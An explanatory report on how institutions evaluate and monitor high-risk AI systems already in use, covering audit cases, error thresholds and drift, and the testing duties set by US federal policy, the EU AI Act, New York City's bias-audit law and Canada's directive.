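# Independent evaluation and continuous monitoring of high-risk AI systems already in use

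## What it means to evaluate and monitor an AI system already in use

Hospitals use AI systems to predict which patients will get worse, police forces use them to pick faces out of a crowd, and employers use them to sort job applications. These are high-risk AI systems, meaning that their output weighs heavily in decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services (US federal policy says "high-impact", and the legal definitions differ). The institution, or deployer in legal language, is the body that uses such a system in its own work. The supplier, or provider, is the body that built the system or sells it. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that machine learning systems are still evaluated mainly before they go into use. An institution that wants to know how its system works today usually has to arrange the testing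 itself. It can commission an evaluation, a thorough test at one point in time, and it can monitor the system, which means measuring it repeatedly between evaluations.

Barcelona's city council runs a job-matching service through its development agency, Barcelona Activa. Analysts at the agency search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and send shortlists to employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited five years of this work, from September 2017 to September 2022, using about 497,000 records, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. The agency had used the platform for years without access to its matching and ranking rules, or to the results of any fairness tests the supplier may have run.

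Men and women did equally well overall, but in the middle salary bands women reached the shortlist at about 79% of the rate of the best-placed group. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the records, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency's own files contained the evidence for all this, but as far as Galdón-Clavell knows, no independent audit had followed those files through the whole process before.

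*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, and that 80% of those users had models from the company that supplies their patient records software. Among users, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after launch, but only 58% did so for most or all of them. Another 18% said they did not know. The figures are self-reported, from a survey that about half of the hospitals returned, and a "yes" could mean anything from a full test to a brief look at a dashboard.

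### How it differs from testing before purchase

An institution that has run a system for a few years has records of real cases and often knows how they turned out, while a buyer has only the supplier's figures and perhaps a trial on sample data. These records are better evidence than any demonstration, but the institution kept them to run a service, so they lack some of the information an evaluator most wants. In Barcelona, 24% of the records lacked the candidate's gender. The agency also had no record of the candidates whom the platform's search had left out, so it could not tell whether the search left out some groups more than others.

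By this time staff also depend on the system, and their habits have become part of how it works. A Barcelona analyst turned each employer's wishes into search terms, ran the search and chose from the results, with no written protocol for the choice. Testing the platform alone would have missed the analyst's part in the process. Most measurement has the same gap. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI covered the model and only 3% covered the full system. Dependence also limits what an evaluator can do. For example, a hospital may be unwilling to switch off its alarms for a month to see what happens without them.

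The system may also have changed since launch. The supplier may have updated the software, or the institution may have altered a setting or begun using the system on people it was never meant for. A change to the system or its use that makes earlier evaluations misleading is a significant modification. After such a change, the test report in the procurement file no longer accurately describes the system or how it is used.

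The largest difference from evaluation before purchase is in how the institution can respond to a bad result. It can no longer simply decline to buy the system, and must instead fix it, restrict its use or stop it, while the work it supports continues and people have already been affected by past errors. Vadlamani and colleagues add that a live system has to be repaired too quickly to retrain the whole model. With so much at stake, people will be tempted to interpret a poor result leniently. The usual safeguard is an acceptance criterion, which is a result, set before the test, that the system must reach to stay in use unchanged.

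### Evaluation, review, audit, certification and monitoring

People use these words loosely, "audit" most of all. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 papers on AI audits that look beyond the model, and found large gaps between what the papers describe and what older industries such as aerospace expect of an audit, including an independent auditor. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for checks on the technology, and "assurance" for those checks combined with checks on process. Because usage varies, a document's title is a poor guide to its contents, and it is safer to ask who did the work and what question they set out to answer.

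| Activity | Who does it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party evaluation | A body that neither built, sold nor uses the system | How well does this system work here, on these cases? |
| Independent review | Someone who had no part in building the system, and who may work for the institution | Is the argument for using the system sound, and what does it leave out? |
| Internal audit | The institution's own audit team | Has the institution followed the law and its own rules? |
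| Conformity assessment under EU law | Usually the supplier | Does the system meet the legal requirements for going on the market? |
| Certification of a management system | An outside certification body | Does the organisation have adequate procedures for managing AI? |
| Monitoring | Usually the institution, sometimes with the supplier | Has anything changed since the last evaluation? |

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, reserves the term "third-party" for a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in what is being tested. An outside firm that acts for the purchaser and under the purchaser's control counts as second-party. If a police force hires a consultant, picks the test images and edits the report, the evaluation is therefore second-party, even if the report is labelled otherwise. The institution can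 pay for a third-party evaluation, but the evaluator has to keep control of the method and the findings.

Independent review requires less separation from the developers. US federal agencies, for example, must have the impact assessment for a high-impact use checked by someone in the agency who took no part in development. This reviewer can spot a missing risk or a weak argument without running the system. Internal auditors are closer still to the people they examine. They have the best access and their audits can be very good, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible and independent.

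Conformity assessment means showing that something fulfils stated requirements. The EU AI Act requires suppliers to do this before a high-risk system reaches the market and again after a substantial modification. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) explains that for most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, including recruitment, the supplier carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. In these cases, an institution that receives the resulting formal declaration is still relying on the supplier's own judgement.

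A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, concerns an organisation and its procedures. NSAI, the Irish national standards body, begins certification by reviewing documents, scope and management commitment. A supplier can earn the certificate and still sell a system that performs badly on a particular hospital's patients. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes accreditation as an assessment of whether a body can certify, test or inspect competently and impartially. Accreditation can therefore help in choosing such a body.

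### Errors and the operating threshold

Many high-risk AI systems give each case a score. Somebody then sets the operating threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert or returns a match, and this choice determines which errors the institution will make.

Suppose a hospital uses a system that scores each patient's risk of sudden deterioration from 0 to 100. Over a year it scores 10,000 patients, 500 of whom deteriorate. These invented figures illustrate a general pattern.

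| Threshold | Deteriorated, alert | Deteriorated, no alert | Stable, alert | Stable, no alert | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 300 | 200 | 190 | 9,310 | 60% | 2% |
| 50 | 400 | 100 | 760 | 8,740 | 80% | 8% |
| 30 | 460 | 40 | 2,375 | 7,125 | 92% | 25% |

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the system finds, which is 300 out of 500 at a threshold of 70. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags, here 190 out of 9,500. Moving the threshold improves one rate and worsens the other, and as the threshold falls, each extra patient found comes with more false alarms. Lowering it from 70 to 50 finds 100 more patients but adds 570 false alarms, or about six for each extra patient. Lowering it again to 30 finds only 60 more, with about 27 false alarms for each. Whether the extra detections justify the false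 alarms depends on what a false alarm leads to. On a ward, it may take up ten minutes of a nurse's time, and repeated false alarms may make the nurse less attentive to later ones. In a police search, it may lead to an innocent person being stopped.

Even when the false positive rate is low, a large share of alerts can be false. At a threshold of 70, the rate is 2%, yet 190 of the 490 alerts (39%) are false because stable patients far outnumber those who deteriorate. If the hospital used the same system where only 100 patients in 10,000 deteriorate, and both rates held, it would get 60 true alerts and 198 false ones. More than three-quarters of the alerts would then be wrong, even though the system had not changed. An evaluation result therefore applies only to a particular threshold and mix of cases, and a supplier's figure that omits either is close to useless to the institution.

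People can also agree on every count in such a table and still reach different verdicts on the system. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Using the same data as the tool's developer, the news organisation ProPublica argued that false positive rates differed by race and disadvantaged Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated across groups, which roughly means that a given score implied the same chance of reoffending for defendants of any group. The dispute is a good reason for auditors to settle the requirements before starting, as ISO/IEC's definition of an audit has them do.

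### Labels and drift

Evaluators need labels to calculate any of these rates. A label is the correct answer for a case, which the evaluator compares with the system's output. In the hospital example, the label is available within days, because the patient either deteriorates or does not. But if a nurse acts on an alert and the patient stays well, the record will look like a false alarm, even if the nurse's action prevented the deterioration.

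Elsewhere labels come late, cost a lot or never arrive. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists this among many difficulties. Barcelona Activa did not systematically collect data on what happened to candidates after the shortlist, and the audit's data did not include their skills or work experience. Galdón-Clavell could compare how often different groups reached the shortlist, which is valuable, but nobody could work out from those records how often the process had passed over the better candidate.

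Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in how its outputs relate to the truth. If the hospital opens a ward for older patients, the incoming data change, and counting patients by age will show this. If a new treatment means that patients with a score of 70 now usually recover, the incoming data may look the same even though the score no longer means what it did. Detecting this second change requires labels, so an institution without them can miss it even if it monitors the system's inputs and outputs.

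Change can also be for the better. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. If the agency had tested only the 2017 records, the result would have been badly out of date by 2022, while testing only the 2022 records would have shown little about what earlier candidates had faced.

### Why evaluation and monitoring need each other

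An evaluator can spend weeks labeling data, compare groups, watch staff at work and look for failures nobody had thought of. The findings start to go out of date as soon as data collection ends. Monitoring provides current information, but it must take little enough effort to repeat every week or month, so it tracks only a few numbers and often has to be done without labels.

At a threshold of 70, the hospital above would see about nine alerts a week. Suppose the number rises to 20 and stays there. The patients may be sicker, or a software update may have raised every score. The hospital can't tell which from the weekly count alone, so it needs a proper test, but without the count it might not have known to run one. It knows that nine alerts a week is normal, and that those alerts were catching 60% of the patients the system was meant to identify, only because of the original evaluation.

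A good evaluation therefore ends with instructions for what comes next. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) asks that an audit state what to monitor, how often, and what change should lead to a fresh assessment. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, goes further and gives each approval an expiry date and conditions that would void it. Reassessment then leads to a decision to renew, restrict, escalate, repair or stop. This avoids rerunning every test all the time, which most institutions could not afford. *R-BED* labels its protocol a proposal and the benefit of its way of allocating monitoring a hypothesis, so the approach still needs evidence to support it.

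The institution starts by finding out which rules bind it, listing its AI systems and choosing which to test first. For each system chosen, it writes down what the test must show, including the acceptance criteria, before anyone has seen a result. It hires an evaluator and secures the data, access and contract rights the evaluator will need, which may mean renegotiating with the supplier. The evaluator tests the system as staff actually use it, and the institution decides whether to keep, fix, restrict or stop it. If the system stays in use, monitoring takes the evaluation's figures as its baseline and continues until the re-test, a new evaluation of the same system. The re-test is scheduled, but it happens sooner if there is a trigger event, which is a change or incident that the institution defined in advance as serious enough. This work needs money and named staff for years, so the budget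 has to cover the monitoring and re-tests as well as the first evaluation.

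## What current rules require, and how far institutions comply

Very few rules require an institution to have an outside body test a high-risk AI system it already uses. US federal agencies must assess and monitor their systems, but their own staff may do all the work. The EU AI Act places most obligations on suppliers, and for most of the sensitive uses, the supplier checks its own system. New York City requires a yearly audit by an independent auditor, but only for hiring and promotion tools, and the audit only compares selection rates. Canada's federal departments must get an expert review of their riskier systems, but only before launch.

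Institutions often fail to meet even these duties. Compliance depends largely on who decides whether a rule covers a system, and in both Washington and New York the institution using the system usually makes that decision.

### What US federal agencies must do

The main US rule comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), better known by its number, M-25-21, applies to AI that agencies already use as well as to new systems. It leaves out national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not follow its risk rules. The memorandum replaced one that the Biden administration had issued in 2024. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared the two and were struck by how much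 had survived. The new version gives less weight to bias and equity, but it keeps the rule that an agency must meet a set of minimum practices or stop using the AI. (Friedler had contributed to the earlier memorandum.)

The practices apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on such things as people's rights, safety, or access to credit, jobs and public services. For each such use, an agency must:

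- test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks
- complete an impact assessment and update it periodically
- monitor performance and harmful effects while the system is in use
- train the people who operate it
- keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public comment, where appropriate

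The memorandum's requirement for pre-deployment testing also covers existing AI, so an agency that never tested a system it has used since 2019, for example, still has to test it. The agency isn't exempt if the supplier keeps the code, model or data secret. In that case, OMB tells agencies to query the system and observe the outputs, or to give the supplier evaluation data and obtain the results. An agency that lets the supplier run the data has to trust it to report the results faithfully.

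The monitoring duty matters most for a system already in use. Agencies must carry out testing and periodic human review "where feasible", and their monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, its data or the setting where staff use it. OMB doesn't specify a metric, sample size or frequency, so an agency could say it was monitoring whether it labeled a few hundred cases every month or only held an annual meeting about the dashboard.

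The impact assessment is more specific. It must state the system's purpose and its expected benefit over the existing process, describe the data, and set out possible effects on privacy and civil rights. It must also include a schedule for reassessment and a procedure for reassessing after a significant modification. Such a modification can also serve as a trigger for re-tests. The agency chooses the interval between scheduled reassessments, so a plan to reassess after five years would seem to satisfy the wording, although few evaluators would rely on figures that old.

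The assessment must also include a cost analysis, which OMB describes as a summary of direct costs and any expected savings. An agency can complete this analysis without budgeting any money for the next test.

The impact assessment then goes to an independent reviewer within the agency. The agency must file the reviewer's comments and show them to the official responsible for accepting the risk. That official can still accept the risk despite severe criticism, but the file records who knew what, which is useful if something later goes wrong.

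Agencies can lawfully avoid the practices in several ways. An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of them for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the chief AI officer has certified them, people can opt out when possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. OMB also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, including facial recognition by police, patient diagnosis, fraud detection in public services, and screening of job applicants, but an official can determine in writing that a particular use on the list is not high-impact.

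Any other high-impact use had to comply by April 3, 2026. If it did not, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it.

### What agencies had done by the deadline, and since

FedScoop, a federal technology news site, contacted 28 agencies around that date. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a very mixed response. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) filled in every compliance field for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. The duty to stop has had some effect. The VA retired four other high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, and the Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any uses that fell short.

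A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory showed that monitoring protocols were still in progress and that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department provided no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The departments of Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had published no update and did not reply.

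Only one waiver turned up. The Department of Energy had waived independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. But the department also listed the tool as not high-impact, in which case it needed no waiver.

Agencies fill in these inventories themselves, so a completed field is weaker evidence than a test report. An inspector general, the watchdog inside a US agency, can ask for the documents behind the entries. For USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), inspectors at the Department of Agriculture picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested high impact and asked to see how the department had classified them. The department's information office had not performed or documented the required reviews.

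Because the inspectors chose those eight by judgement, the result can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the department's 82 operational uses. The inspectors also doubted the count of 82, because the department relied entirely on staff to report their own AI once a year. They estimated that 73 of the 82 had gone into operation without the formal security authorisation that the department's own rules require. The department accepted all four recommendations and promised a department-wide rule on impact assessments by the end of September 2026. It was also exploring a contract for third-party testing but had set no final date as of March.

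Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. The department has over 50 high-impact uses at various stages, including Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph a person and match the face against a database. Agents began using it in May 2025, according to FedScoop's reporting on the January inventory. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had now filled in most of the risk fields and had retired two tools. One was "Hurricane Score", which had rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond since 2019, and the other was a résumé-screening tool that had lasted a few months.

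Other changes in the July inventory are harder to defend. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate tracking tool back to "pilot", although it had been operational since September 2025, and removed its risk information too. Pilot status can exempt a system from the minimum practices. A translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed. The department did raise one tool to high-impact, a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration.

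### Deciding that a system is not high-impact

The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy had also downgraded uses in April. The Energy cases were two Microsoft Copilot assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An office assistant may well not belong in the category, so a downgrade can be a correction. But it also removes the duty to test, and the agency that decides on the downgrade is the one that gains most from it.

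AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), a compilation of the agencies' 2025 lists, counts 445 high-impact systems and another 110 that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not. Agencies thus removed about one in five of these 555 systems from the category.

Two cases from later in 2026 show what the disagreement is about. In September the inspector general of the Small Business Administration reported that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a pilot, missing from the agency's inventory, to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. OMB presumes that fraud detection in government services is high-impact, so the managers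 needed a written determination or, failing that, a pilot certification from the chief AI officer. The agency accepted all the inspector general's recommendations.

In the other case, the Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal human resources policy, told agencies in August that several common uses of AI in hiring, including evaluating applicants, are generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the office reasons that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, the AI's output is no longer the principal basis for the decision, because the official's own review justifies it. The office added that human oversight alone does not exempt a use. Under OMB's memorandum, too, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

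Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this part. A tool that summarises candidates and recommends some of them can strongly influence the outcome without being subject to any of the minimum practices.

Who is right depends on how officials use the recommendation. An agency could test this by giving officials the same files with and without the AI's summary and comparing their decisions. Without such evidence, the agency is only assuming that busy officials review cases independently. In October, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The Federation of American Scientists warns that agencies short of money and technical staff, including those whose tools most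 affect people with low incomes, may struggle to build these safeguards.

### The EU AI Act after the July 2026 amendments

The main duties in Europe have not started. Legislators had planned to apply the AI Act's rules for many high-risk systems from August 2026, but the technical standards that suppliers would use to show compliance were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

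Suppliers will still assess most Annex III systems themselves, and outside bodies have a role in assessing only the biometric ones, such as facial recognition. For a medical device, the existing device law determines the procedure, which often involves an outside body. But even this assessment is about the product as sold.

After the sale, the supplier must collect and analyse data on how the system performs, following a written monitoring plan. The July amendments removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first suppliers need it. An institution that wants to see its supplier's monitoring results should therefore agree on access in the contract.

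Article 26 of the Act requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions for use and to pass relevant information back to the supplier. If those instructions barely mention monitoring, the deployer has little monitoring to do. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The article does not require the deployer to measure error rates against labels or to hire an evaluator.

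Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers must also do their own assessment of how certain high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before first using them, and update it when the facts change. The amendments let them refer to an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating the same material.

Article 111(2) is the most important provision for an institution that already runs a system. Under it, the Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. The cut-off depends on when the system's type and model first went on the market. If a supplier first sold a recruitment tool in 2025 and never significantly changes its design, private employers that use it will have no high-risk duties under the Act, even if they buy their first licence in 2029.

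Public authorities get no such permanent exemption. The supplier and deployers of an older system "intended to be used by public authorities" must comply by 2 August 2030. A table by the law firm Cooley is easy to misread because it lists that date as the deadline for public-authority systems in general. Article 111(2) sets the date for systems already on the market, so a new Annex III system that reaches a public authority in 2028 does not have until 2030 to comply. It is less clear whether a commercial platform such as the one in Barcelona counts as intended for public authorities, because its supplier also sells it to private employers. Settling that may require a lawyer or a court.

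One amendment that could help evaluators now allows deployers of high-risk systems to process especially sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases. Deployers must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also protect the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the amendment does not oblige anyone to look for bias. The conditions also forbid other parties to access the data, so an institution would need legal advice before letting an outside evaluator work with it, even on the institution's own computers.

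### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to requiring employers to commission a third-party evaluation of a system in use. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers that use an automated employment decision tool must have an independent bias audit every year, post the results publicly and notify candidates that the tool is in use. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Its rules disqualify an auditor who helped to build, distribute or use the tool, or who has a job with or a financial interest in the employer or the supplier. The employer or supplier still chooses and pays the auditor.

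The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The Barcelona audit's 79% for women in the middle salary bands would be an impact ratio of 0.79 here.

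The law requires ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. An invented example with 1,000 applicants and only two racial groups shows why the combined ratios matter.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 152 | 30.4% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 146 | 29.2% | 0.96 |
| White applicants | 800 | 248 | 31.0% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 200 | 50 | 25.0% | 0.81 |
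| White men | 400 | 120 | 30.0% | 0.94 |
| White women | 400 | 128 | 32.0% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 32 | 32.0% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 18 | 18.0% | 0.56 |

The tool passes men and women at almost the same rate. The ratio of pass rates between racial groups is just above 0.80, the level below which a ratio was generally considered evidence of adverse impact under US federal guidelines from 1978. But Black women pass at little more than half the rate of white women or Black men, and the separate figures for sex and race barely show this.

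Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum ratio. An employer can post a ratio of 0.56 and keep using the tool, although anyone who sues under discrimination law may be able to use the ratio as evidence. The ratio also does not show whether the tool selects the better candidates, because the calculation uses no labels of candidate quality. A tool that picked people at random would score close to 1.00 for every large group.

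*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports an early test of compliance in which 155 students looked for the required postings from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The roughly 95% of employers with no audit report were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, this means roughly that the tool's output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrules them. Employers judge for themselves whether their tool qualifies. An employer with no posting may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law, and the students could not tell which from its website. Nearly all the audits they did find reported ratios above 0.80, possibly because employers with worse results had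 found reasons not to publish.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective" and found faults in both complaint handling and compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17. The sample is small and the cases are only potential violations, so it would be unwise to infer a citywide rate from them, but they do show that the department missed most of the potential violations that could be found at these companies.

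Part of the reason is that the department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a statement by the Comptroller reprinted in the local news blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An employer that posted a flawed audit was thus easier to catch than one that posted nothing.

The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned uses that discriminate (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). It does not require an audit, so employers there must decide for themselves how to find out whether their tools discriminate.

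### Canada's peer review

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems developed or bought since April 2020 that federal departments use to make administrative decisions about people, or to help officials make them. A department first completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four levels based on how serious and how reversible its effects could be. Level I needs no peer review. At levels II and III the department must consult at least one qualified expert, and at level IV at least two. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into production.

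The experts can come from a university, a research organisation, a specialist contractor or another part of government. This usually makes the reviewer more independent of the project than M-25-21 requires, and publication lets outsiders judge the review. But peer review under the directive mainly examines the design before launch, and the reviewer does not have to measure anything on live cases. Departments must monitor outcomes once the system is running. They must also review the impact assessment whenever the system's functions or scope change, and on a schedule that they set themselves, as US agencies do.

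The four rules compare as follows, with the EU's duties for suppliers and deployers shown separately.

| Rule | Who must check | How independent | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The agency | Reviewer took no part in development but works in the agency | Ongoing monitoring; reassessment on the agency's own schedule and after significant modifications |
| EU AI Act, supplier's duties | The supplier, with an outside body for some biometric systems and many regulated products | Not independent for most Annex III uses | Before sale and after substantial modification; monitoring throughout use |
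| EU AI Act, deployer's duties | The institution | Not independent | Ongoing, following the supplier's instructions; from December 2027 at the earliest |
| New York City Local Law 144 | An auditor whom the employer or supplier hires | No role in the tool and no financial interest in either company | Every year |
| Canada's directive | The department, plus one or two experts at levels II to IV | Experts may come from universities, contractors or elsewhere in government | Peer review before launch; impact assessment on the department's own schedule and after changes |

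## Deciding which systems to test and what the test must show

### Starting from an inventory

An institution needs a list of the systems it uses before it can choose which to test, and first lists tend to leave systems out. In 2025 California's state government reported that it used no high-risk automated decision systems. A year later it reported six, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). They include COMPAS, the risk tool in the dispute described earlier, which the state's prisons had used for at least a decade, and a tool that the state's employment department uses to look for fraud in unemployment claims. In the last week of 2020, a fraud detection system at that department paused payments to 600,000 people.

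The longer list came from closer questioning. California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) explains that the department surveyed 182 state agencies and then interviewed those that had reported a high-risk system. It asked whether the automated feature was in use, whether it affected people in a legal or similarly significant way, which area of life it affected, and whether staff acted on the output at once or considered it as part of a longer review. Six agencies then withdrew their entries. Any institution can ask its own departments the same questions, but the interviews covered only agencies that had reported a system, so the department could still have missed an agency that wrongly reported none.

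It is therefore worth checking staff answers against payments to software suppliers, and asking each supplier which AI features its products contain. The internal list should be complete even if the institution publishes a shorter one. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, counts 126 active AI uses at the federal tax agency. The agency kept 65 of them off its public list because they were too sensitive or were exempt as research. In an earlier review, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate entries in the lists of 15 of 20 federal agencies.

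### Ranking the systems

An institution may soon list more AI systems than its budget allows it to test. The US health department's list grew from 271 AI uses in 2024 to 447 in 2025 (Government Executive, 2026). The institution needs a rule for choosing which systems to test, preferably one written before anyone argues for or against a particular system.

Public auditors and bank regulators already use risk to decide which systems to test. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (2022) selected algorithms in current use by their impact on citizens and businesses and their risk of irresponsible use, while covering several policy areas and types of algorithm. Six of the nine fell short, according to the court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). This result is not an estimate for the whole government,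 because the auditors selected for risk. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced bank guidance from 2011. RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises the new approach as fitting validation and monitoring to each model's complexity, purpose and exposure.

Such criteria still have to be weighed against each other. The rule below is one invented way to do it.

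| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm from an error | 1: a nuisance, soon put right | 3: weeks without money or a service | 9: lasting harm to health, liberty or family life |
| People affected each year | 1: under 1,000 | 2: 1,000 to 20,000 | 3: over 20,000 |
| Staff reliance on the output | 1: staff decide before they see it | 2: staff see it first but often depart from it | 3: staff nearly always follow it, or it takes effect by itself |
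| Time since the last test | 1: under a year | 2: one to two years | 3: over two years, or never |
| Changes since then | 1: none | 2: a setting or the staff procedure | 3: a new version or a new kind of case, or nobody knows |

Multiplying the first three scores gives a rough measure of how much harm the system could do. Adding the last two shows how far the institution's evidence has aged. The priority is the product of these two results. Here is the rule applied to three systems at an imaginary county.

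| | Benefits eligibility | Child-protection risk score | Parking-permit chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| People a year | 3 (40,000) | 2 (1,200) | 3 (90,000) |
| Reliance | 3 (staff follow 96% of recommendations) | 2 (staff depart from a third of scores) | 3 (answers go straight to residents) |
| Time since last test | 3 (never) | 2 (14 months) | 3 (never) |
| Changes | 3 (unknown) | 1 (none) | 3 (frequent updates) |
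| Priority | 27 × 6 = 162 | 36 × 3 = 108 | 9 × 6 = 54 |

The county tests the benefits system first. If the supplier then replaced the child-protection model, that system's score for changes would rise from 1 to 3 and its priority from 108 to 180, putting it at the top of the list. The steep severity scale keeps the child-protection tool above the chatbot. With severity scores of 1, 2 and 3, the chatbot would still get 54 but the child-protection tool only 36, and few people would defend that order. The numbers are value judgements, so a senior official should approve them, and nobody should read much into a small difference between two totals.

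Evaluators can easily misjudge reliance on a tool if they look only at its official role. California's prison counsellors can override COMPAS when they use it to plan rehabilitation. The same prison department also uses a tool that scores a person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 5, based largely on criminal history. A score of 5 excludes the person from community reentry programmes, and the department cannot change the software's scores. People who want to appeal must go to the county that reported their criminal record. Both tools nominally support staff, but the second should get the highest reliance score.

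### Defining what the evaluator will test

The inventory names a product, but a test needs a much more exact description. *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, from the AI evaluation research group TAIRC, recommends a dated configuration record that links the supplier's general documents to the service being tested. For a system built on a language model, the record would cover the model version, the instructions given to the model, the documents it can search, any filters, and every company that can alter the output. A change to any of these may be a significant modification, even if the product's name stays the same.

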